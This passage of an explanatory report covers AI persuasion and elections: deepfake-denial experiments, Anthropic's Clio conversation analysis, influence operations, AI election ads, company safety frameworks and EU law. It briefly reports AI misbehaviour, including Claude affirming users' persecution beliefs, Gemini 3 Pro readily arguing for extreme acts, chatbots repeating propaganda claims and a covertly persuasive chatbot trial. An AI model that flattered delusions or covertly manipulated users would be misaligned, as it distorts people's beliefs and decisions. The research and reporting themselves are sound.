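The tactic worked against written reports. In the 2021 experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the rival party became less opposed. Against video, the tactic worked in only one of four tests. People may find it harder to dismiss something they have watched, but the politician's claims also differed slightly. The politician said the written story was false but alleged that the video was a deepfake, which is a more elaborate claim.

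It is less clear that the tactic works by changing what people believe. Most experiments found no clear effect on belief in the scandal, but in the last one, which asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to about 35%. Some people may instead have admired the politician for fighting back.

One experiment compared the uncertainty claim (that the story is fake) with an apology and a simple denial. The claim won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but it wasn't clearly better than the simple denial. This weakens the case that fear of fakes creates the dividend, since politicians could deny things long before AI. Schiff and colleagues point out that an atmosphere of distrust may have made simple denials more effective too, a possibility their experiments can't test.

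The false claims didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but the apology probably raised trust by confirming that the reporting was right. The effect of a single false claim is also weak evidence of what years of them might do.

The video results are the most relevant to generated media but also the most likely to be out of date, because the experiments ended before realistic video generators were widely available. Between the two video tests, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and the one successful claim against video came in the later test. Schiff and colleagues offer other explanations for this result, including stronger party loyalty just after the 2022 elections. Viewers who know how good fakes have become may now find it easier to believe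 that a genuine video is fake, but a new experiment is needed to test this.

The participants also heard only the politician's side. In another experiment, the same researchers found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain. In a real scandal, someone would have to prove that the recording is genuine before people have made up their minds.

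## Evidence from real use: conversation records, influence operations and elections

An experiment can show what a politician gains by calling a real video fake, but not how often politicians try it. Once a model is in public use, researchers can study how often such things happen from three main sources: companies' records of conversations, investigations of accounts that misuse a model, and collections of AI-made material that reached voters. These sources have no control group, so they are better evidence of how common something is than of how it affects people.

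### Sorting private conversations

People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' plans, so a company that studies these conversations has to limit who reads them. Millions of messages a day are also too many for any team to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's solution, a system in which AI models read the conversations and analysts see only summaries.

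1. A model describes each conversation, for instance by its subject, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups descriptions with similar numbers.
3. The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
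5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private.
6. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to "writing a dark comedy".

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on nearly 20,000 invented chats whose subjects they already knew. It put 94% under the right heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, so its accuracy on them may be lower.

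An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, disputes that the layers give enough protection. Tamkin and colleagues had already acknowledged that no single layer can guarantee privacy and that the system offers no formal mathematical guarantee.

The analysis also left out business customers and everyone who uses Claude through the developer interface. A political campaign that used a model to text voters would normally go through that interface, so its conversations wouldn't appear in the results.

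### Why rare categories are hard to count

Accuracy of 94% is high enough to find that more than a tenth of Claude conversations are about building websites and apps, but far too low to count something that happens once in a thousand conversations.

Suppose the user is becoming dependent on the model in 0.1% of a million conversations. A classifier catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false-positive rate).

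| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other conversations | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged conversations are real cases. A company that simply published the flagged share would report 1.09%, which is 11 times the true rate.

If *s* is the share of real cases that the classifier catches and *f* is its false-positive rate, the company can correct for the errors:

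**true rate = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)**

Here the correction gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. But it works only if the company knows *f* very precisely. If its checks had put *f* at 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimate would have fallen to 0.04%. Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.05 points takes about 150,000 hand-labelled ordinary conversations. Reading a few hundred flagged conversations and counting the mistakes takes much less work, but then people have to read the conversations that users would most want to keep private.

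In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement with the model's, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to do. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

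Severe potential to distort reality was the most common of the three severe problems, found in about 1,140 conversations (0.076%). In some of them, the model agreed with users that they were being watched and persecuted, and treated technical glitches as proof.

That 0.076% includes any false alarms, so the false-positive rate can't be higher, which makes it far lower than the 1% in the example. But a false-positive rate of 0.04% would still mean that about half the flagged conversations were mistakes, and the published check doesn't rule this out. It found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard when there are only four levels. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones.

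Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found distorted beliefs of this kind in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%. The narrow intervals account for sampling error but not classification errors. Sharma and colleagues consider the figures a likely lower bound, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The initial filter also missed just over 10% of relevant conversations, which suggests further undercounting, but false alarms would inflate the figures.

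### How often the important conversations happen

The rate of harmful conversations depends heavily on what people use a service for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. If the rate were 8% for relationships and 1% for everything else, a service where 5% of conversations concern relationships would report 1.35%, and one where half do would report 4.5%, even with the same model. The Claude figures are therefore a poor guide to rates on companion apps.

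Reported rates also depend on whether a company counts conversations or people. About one Claude conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis, but one such user may have many conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.03% of ChatGPT messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, compared with about 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people.

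Political conversations are far more common, at least around an election. On Election Day 2026, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 10% touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Both shares would probably be lower in an ordinary week.

Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5% and 18% of the chats in two other collections were political (reported in Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). One collection comes from Grok, and the other, WildChat, consists of ChatGPT conversations that users donated. Neither represents all chatbot users. Tamkin and colleagues, for instance, found that WildChat contains unusually many requests for image prompts. For the population as a whole, Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said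 they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

In both Nagler's data and Anthropic's, most people wanted facts, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters tend to know little about these contests and see few other messages about them, so a slanted answer might have more influence there than in a Senate race.

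### What influence operations use models for

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Companies find these operations partly by looking for patterns across accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe how Clio exposed a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Hundreds of similar article requests from linked accounts look suspicious even when each request looks innocent on its own.

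OpenAI publishes the most detailed public case studies of covert political campaigns. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes four. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. According to the *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators used fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer to criticize the United States. They also asked ChatGPT to write code to automate logins on several social networks, help tidy lists of usernames, and polish their own work reports.

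Much of this is office work that has little to do with persuasion. Using a model for it saves the operators time but also gives investigators an unusually good view of how the operation runs.

A model's refusal doesn't necessarily stop an influence campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked it to edit status reports about a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and that a Chinese operator used more than one company's model.

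Bans have similar limits. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called Stop News in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the operation had returned with material aimed at Africa and the UK, and had used other companies' tools to make videos.

### Judging how far an operation reached

Investigators often judge reach with the Breakout Scale, published by Brookings, an American research institute. It has six levels:

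1. The material stays within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to other communities on that platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading.
3. It spreads among communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside social networks pick it up.
5. A celebrity or politician repeats it.
6. It leads to a policy response, violence or another concrete action.

The scale is useful because operators can buy followers and fake likes, so raw numbers exaggerate their success. But it measures only how far the material spread, not whether anyone believed it. When OpenAI disrupted five operations from China, Iran, Israel and Russia in May 2024, none scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

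Some operations in 2026 got further. Ahmed describes one that OpenAI disclosed in October, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. They tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of the work. That seems to reach level 4. It is still unclear how many people read the stories, and people planted false articles in newspapers long before chatbots existed.

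Operators can also invent the institution that gives their material authority. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. Its website had dozens of articles credited to people who hadn't written them and a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Fortune (2026) found that the listed experts included two who had died before the institute was founded and one who didn't know the site was using her name. The institute insists it is a legitimate think tank.

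Case studies rarely show what AI added, because they usually begin after the operators have adopted it. *Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues, is an exception. It covers a Russian-linked propaganda site before and after the site started using a language model. Afterwards, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is good evidence that AI can increase a propagandist's output without making it less persuasive. But the comparison covers only one site, whose owners may have changed other things at the same time.

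All these reports count only operations that someone detected and chose to publish. If a company catches half of all operations one year and 80% the next, its published cases will rise by 60% even if the true number stays the same. An operator who runs a downloadable model on their own computer has no account for a company to notice or ban. The low scores from 2024 also cover only detected operations, and the best-hidden ones may have been the most successful.

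Chatbots now also spread material from influence operations. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. The Breakout Scale has no level for chatbots repeating an operation's claims. Voters who ask about a rumour may take it more seriously when a familiar company's product repeats it than when a stranger posts it, but nobody has published how many voters got such an answer.

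### Counting fakes in 2024

Before the 2024 elections, experts warned that deepfakes could mislead large numbers of voters. PolitiFact reports that sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns. Researchers then found fewer fakes than many had expected.

PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) reports that the Alan Turing Institute found 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the British, French and European Union elections that summer. Only one Briton in 20 recognized any of the most widely shared political deepfakes. It also cites the News Literacy Project, which collected nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the US presidential race and linked 6% of them to generative AI.

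In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world, collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intention to deceive in half of them. For example, some campaigns had used AI for translation or satire.

These counts measure different things, and none is a total. The first includes only fakes that went viral, the second only those a fact-checking project noticed, and the third only those a magazine heard about. All three miss most of what circulates in private group chats. The 6% figure is the most informative because it includes a comparison. It shows that the great majority of the falsehoods people noticed didn't need AI.

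### From isolated cases to $187 million

AI-made campaign material became more prominent in 2025. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, notes that more than 100 national elections were due that year and that the tools had developed rapidly since 2024. Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) gives two American examples. In Virginia, the Republican John Reid debated an AI version of Ghazala Hashmi, who had declined to debate him and went on to win the race for lieutenant governor. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's campaign posted a deepfake advertisement attacking his opponent and soon deleted it.

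The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, kept a running count of advertisements for the 2026 midterms that used AI. Its researchers looked for disclaimers, followed news reports and had staff watch for AI visuals. They then added an estimate of what each sponsor had spent on showing the advertisement.

| Count published | Advertisements found | Spending |
|---|---|---|
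| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | At least $137 million |

*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) is the source of the October figures. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election, cites a final figure from the journalism institute Poynter that was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount.

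That comparison implies that campaigns spent only about $62,000 on such advertisements in 2024, which is hard to believe. Brookings's examples from that year include a deepfake attack advertisement and a candidate's video with AI-made scenery. The ratio probably reflects both how few AI advertisements people identified in 2024 and a real increase in the number that campaigns made in 2026. The increase during 2026 is more reliable, although some of it may come from researchers getting better at finding these advertisements.

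The spending also doesn't measure deception, because an advertisement counts in full whether it invents a speech by an opponent or uses AI to improve a background. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that 69% of the advertisements found by September didn't disclose their use of AI, but federal law doesn't require them to. Republican candidates and groups had sponsored 80% of the advertisements and Democratic ones 11%. Journalists and staff may notice one party's advertisements more readily, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

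### Have the effects been overstated?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that political misinformation isn't mainly an AI problem. AI makes false material easier to produce, but this was already easy, and the hard part is getting people to see it. They also point out that people could have made many of the 2024 fakes without AI, for instance by mislabelling an old video. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay similarly argue that people who want to read falsehoods about the other side already have more than enough, so adding to the supply may change little.

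The 2024 counts support these arguments, at least against the fear of large numbers of convincing fakes. Brookings describes a general consensus that AI was not widely used to deceive voters in the American general election, but adds that this consensus rests on incomplete evidence. Image tools were also worse in 2024 and institutions were on high alert, so the low counts don't show what would have happened without those precautions.

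The argument about distribution has become weaker since then, at least for some users of AI. It works well for an unknown operator with no audience. It doesn't apply to a campaign that can spend millions on airtime, and it applies less to an operation whose stories appear in real newspapers or in a chatbot's answers, because both already have a way to reach people. It is still unclear whether the AI version persuades more people than the advertisement or article it replaced, and counting advertisements doesn't measure that.

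Some possible harms don't require anyone to be fooled. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) quotes the law professor Nathaniel Persily, who worries less about people believing fakes than about bad actors dismissing real evidence. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, says that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative feelings even in viewers who know the scene is synthetic. Another researcher, Kreps, suggests that constant vigilance is tiring and may lead people to assume everything is fake. Counting viral deepfakes would miss these harms. The experts' comments are reasons to investigate but don't measure any effect, and the experiments on false denials found no loss of trust in the media compared with silence.

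Private conversations are an even larger gap in the evidence, since nobody outside the company can see them. The eight-week trial of a covertly persuasive chatbot found a very small effect per user, which makes a large hidden shift in opinion less likely. But it tested only one policy, in chats that were mostly about other things. On Election Day, many people asked directly about voting, and in obscure contests they often wanted help deciding how to vote. If a model consistently described one side of a ballot measure more favourably, fact-checkers would have no fake content to find. Researchers could test for such a slant by asking several chatbots the same questions about local contests before the next election, then asking a random sample of voters which of those answers they had seen.

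## How results enter release decisions and law

A developer that finds its model unusually persuasive or manipulative has to decide whether to release it. The largest companies publish frameworks for such decisions, which set out the risks they test for and the results that would delay a release. The company first describes a scenario in which the model contributes to serious harm. It then sets a threshold, which is the level of ability that would make the scenario realistic. It tests the model against this threshold, judges the result and adds safeguards if necessary.

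Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies these steps to several risks, two of which appear in the table. An alert threshold is a lower level that warns the company that a model may be approaching the full threshold.

| Step | Cyberattacks | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Experts estimated the cost of each stage of more than ten major attacks and how far AI could reduce it | Experts picked the high-risk areas where severe harm seemed least remote |
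| Threshold | Enough help with major attacks to cause additional severe harm | Enough manipulative ability to cause additional severe harm |
| Test | Hacking challenges, of which the model solved 11 of 12 in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one | Experiments with people |
| Judgement | Alert threshold reached, full threshold not reached | Neither threshold reached |
| Safeguards | Kept in place as a precaution | No extra ones required |

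The cost estimates help Google interpret a hacking score, because a model that can do more of the work makes an attack cheaper. It is much harder to say how many people a model would have to persuade to cause severe harm.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its framework, in December 2023. The framework graded each risk low, medium, high or critical, and barred OpenAI from releasing any model that still scored high after safeguards. For persuasion, "high" meant roughly that a model was more persuasive than almost any human writer. In 2024 OpenAI rated its o1 model medium, judging it about as persuasive as human writers but not more persuasive than the best of them.

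In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves formal tracking for risks that meet five criteria:

1. *Plausible.* There is an identifiable way for advanced AI to lead to severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* The harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
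4. *Net new.* Nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People would feel the harm immediately, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Three risks qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the high level on any of them needs safeguards or security controls. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI also listed five risks for further research, including self-replication and nuclear weapons but not persuasion.

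OpenAI announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which says the company will instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The announcement doesn't say which criteria persuasion fails.

Severity is more likely than measurability to be the main obstacle. Researchers can test persuasion by randomly assigning people to a persuasive conversation, whereas they can't let participants release a pathogen. But a manipulated election might kill nobody and have no clear economic cost, so the definition of severe harm excludes much of what people fear from political persuasion, however strong the evidence.

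The last two criteria are more debatable. Propagandists could already hire writers in 2021, but they couldn't have afforded a long personal conversation with each of a million voters. Most measured persuasion effects fade within months, which makes them look remediable, but a vote cast before the effect fades still counts until the next election.

Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* at the time that the change looked like a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, said the change ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and people living under authoritarian governments.

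In later experiments, AI models proved more persuasive than elite human debaters, which strengthens the critics' case. The experiments tested live debate rather than writing, so the results don't exactly match the 2023 levels, but they would make a "medium" rating hard to defend. Under the old rules, a higher rating would have required OpenAI to show that its safeguards reduced the risk before releasing such a model.

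There is also a reasonable case for OpenAI's approach. A persuasive model's effect depends heavily on who uses it and how many people it reaches, and the company can see much of that only after release. Its investigations have exposed real operations that no laboratory test would have revealed. But a company can test models before release and also investigate misuse afterwards. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, no persuasion score would delay a release.

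### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) went the other way that September and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The current wording comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which the company revised in April. A model reaches the threshold if it meets three conditions:

- It can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over the course of its interactions with people.
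- It can do so in high-stakes settings that Google has identified.
- The result could reasonably be additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

The definition gives no figure for a "substantial" change. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

Google recommends fairly modest protection against theft for a model that reaches this level, because it expects manipulation to do damage more slowly than some other threats and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both reasons are plausible for a long propaganda campaign, but less so for a false story on the eve of an election, when there is little time to respond.

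The April revision also introduced a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set these levels for weapons and for the risk of AI systems undermining human control, but not for manipulation. A model that could cause significant but not severe harm by manipulating people would therefore pass, although Google says it may add more levels later.

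### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

According to the 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the model was more effective at manipulation than material made without generative AI, but it showed no significant gain over earlier models and didn't reach the alert threshold for manipulation. Google DeepMind judged the model acceptable to release because it had reached none of the framework's full thresholds.

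The assessment focused on outcome harms, such as financial loss or damage to democracy, and gave less weight to process harms. This is consistent with the framework, which is about what a model enables people to do. However, a model could pass while often using manipulative tactics, provided that they didn't lead to severe harm.

Nine months later the results were similar. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, reports that the model had some ability to influence beliefs and behaviour in one-to-one conversations but stayed below the alert threshold. The company warns that its tests may underestimate the model's abilities and that attackers could operate on a large scale if the model had no safeguards. It released the model with updated safeguards against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, but said only that it continued to develop its safeguards against manipulation.

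Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) treats manipulation at much greater length. Its assessment against the threshold takes up about 11 pages, more than the equivalent parts on weapons and cyberattacks combined. The report also covers threat scenarios, efforts to bring out the model's full ability, and testing by independent testers. But the chapter on misuse safeguards has separate sections only for cyberattacks and weapons, so the report gives less space to testing whether Google's defences would stop manipulation.

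Google may also revise an alert threshold if a model reaches it but the company considers the model far from the full threshold and the risk acceptable. It also recalibrated its assessments in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the earlier alert threshold for weapons, but the later Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new one, which Google describes as better matched to real-world harm. Better calibration is a good reason to change a threshold, but the change makes "below the alert level" harder to compare from year to year.

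### Tests outside the thresholds

Companies also publish system cards or model cards, which are safety reports on individual models. Many results in these reports have no threshold, so a bad score may lead to more training but won't necessarily prevent a release.

Companies choose different tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of dangerous abilities, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) described safeguards for political objectivity and against sycophancy. OpenAI's cards have included the emotional reliance score since late 2025.

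Anthropic tests political balance with paired requests, such as one for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and another for an essay supporting the Republican alternative. A grading model checks whether both answers are equally detailed and helpful. In November 2025 Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs and rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of them, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for GPT-5. Claude was also the grader, so small differences between the companies' scores mean little.

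OpenAI had published a different test the month before. Its roughly 500 questions covered 100 topics and ranged in wording from neutral to politically charged. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias.

Neither test measures how much a model influences people. A model that wrote extremely persuasive essays for both parties would get a perfect score for balance, yet two campaigns could use it to mislead their own supporters. A slightly biased model that changes nobody's mind would score lower, even though it would do less harm.

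### Harm that stays below a threshold

Reports often compare a new model with the previous one, which can hide a gradual increase in persuasiveness. Suppose a company tests each model on 1,000 people and about half of them change their minds. The difference between two models must exceed about 4.4 percentage points to be statistically significant. If every release is 2 points more persuasive than the last, each comparison will probably show no significant gain, but after five releases the total increase is 10 points.

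Google's threshold largely avoids this problem because its baseline is a world without generative AI. The lack of clear improvement in Gemini 3 Pro over earlier models is therefore weak evidence of safety by itself, since those models may already have been harmful. The comparison with non-AI material is more useful, and it showed that the model did have an effect.

Other parts of the process still depend on what competitors do. When Google decides whether safeguards are good enough, it can consider whether rival models are similarly capable and poorly protected, since its own release would then add less risk. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to acknowledge the change publicly and not to meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Each company could be right that its own model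 adds little risk while the total risk from all of them keeps rising.

A small effect can also reach more people than a large one if the model has enough users. A model that changes the minds of 1% of its 100 million users affects a million people, while one that changes 20% of 50,000 users affects 10,000, yet few assessors would call a 1% effect substantial. Google DeepMind considers how widely it plans to deploy a model, but its framework requires this only after the model has reached a threshold, so until then an assistant for a few companies faces the same test as a chatbot for billions of people.

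The framework also defines misuse as harm caused by "threat actors", so it fits propaganda better than unintended harm to users from a chatbot's ordinary flattery.

Google also considered misuse by its own staff and concluded that background checks and access restrictions were enough. The Grok episode of May 2025 gives reason to doubt this, at least for the industry as a whole, because someone changed the chatbot's instructions without authorization, and doing so did not require a more persuasive model.

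A threshold based on a model's ability to manipulate can also miss its willingness to do so. Google had found Gemini 3 Pro below its alert threshold for manipulation, but Kowal and colleagues found that the model readily argued for extreme acts at its low reasoning setting. A company that relied only on the threshold would have missed a serious fault that other developers had shown they could fix.

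### What European law requires

Company frameworks are largely voluntary, and companies can rewrite them. The European Union has gone further than most governments in turning these concerns into legal duties, through the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The table shows the rules that apply in December 2026. It lists maximum fines, with percentages based on a company's worldwide annual turnover. Under the AI Act, the maximum for large companies is generally the higher of the two amounts.

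| Rule | Whom it covers | In force since | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulative techniques | Companies and organizations that supply or use AI systems in the EU | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| Marking and disclosure of synthetic media | Makers of generative tools, and professional users who publish deepfakes | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Systemic-risk duties for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most powerful models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
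| Systemic-risk duties under the Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | August 2023 for the first services | 6% |

### The ban on manipulative techniques

The AI Act doesn't ban persuasion, or even all manipulation. Its main ban applies when four conditions hold together:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
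2. The techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers systems that have this effect as well as systems designed to have it. A related ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a significantly harmful way. This second ban could matter for companion chatbots used by teenagers or by people in debt.

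Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues, which bears on the first condition, and a control group provides evidence for the third. Their experiments are much weaker evidence for the fourth, because the funds and supplements were invented. A regulator would need to show that real users lost money, damaged their health or suffered comparable harm, or were reasonably likely to. Companies' conversation records would often be the best source of that evidence.

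### Marks on synthetic media

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for synthetic media between the companies that make generative tools and the professionals who use them. The companies must ensure that software can detect that text, images, audio and video from their tools are AI-generated. Professional users must tell the audience when they publish a deepfake, though the requirements are lighter for obvious satire and art. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Companies that make chatbots must ensure that people are told they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious.

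These duties began on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May to give makers of existing tools until 2 December to add the marks. The disclosure duty doesn't cover people acting in a purely personal capacity, so someone who posts a fake image as a private joke doesn't have to label it. The duty may cover foreign propagandists, but they are unlikely to comply, so the rules should work better for ordinary advertising and publishing than for covert operations.

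### Harmful manipulation in the code of practice

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation.

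The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This description explicitly includes scale, whereas Google's threshold starts from how strongly a model affects the people who talk to it. Under the code, each company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, so two signatories could measure the same effect and reach different decisions.

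OpenAI signed the code a few months after dropping persuasion from its own framework, so it took on a duty in Europe to assess a risk it had stopped tracking for its own release decisions. Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed too. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the manipulation requirement. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, so it must show compliance by other means.

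### Duties for large platforms

The Digital Services Act covers the services through which much AI-made content reaches people. The largest platforms and search engines must assess their systemic risks at least once a year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to elections, public debate, public health, and users' physical and mental wellbeing. Platforms and search engines must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and these steps can include labelling deepfakes. They must also pay for an independent audit.

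A standalone chatbot doesn't automatically fall under these rules, because the Act was written for platforms and search engines. ChatGPT's search feature is the clearest borderline case. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for it in 2025, well above the 45 million threshold, but the systemic-risk duties begin only after the Commission formally designates a service.

The Digital Services Act has produced the clearest enforcement so far. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor public record of advertisements and barriers to researchers' access to data. Outsiders need advertising records and platform data to measure how far AI-made political material spreads, although none of the faults concerned AI persuasion itself.

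In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation into X, over whether the company properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the platform, including the spread of manipulated sexual images. Because the duty is to assess such risks before launch, the Commission could find a violation without proving that the features changed anyone's beliefs.
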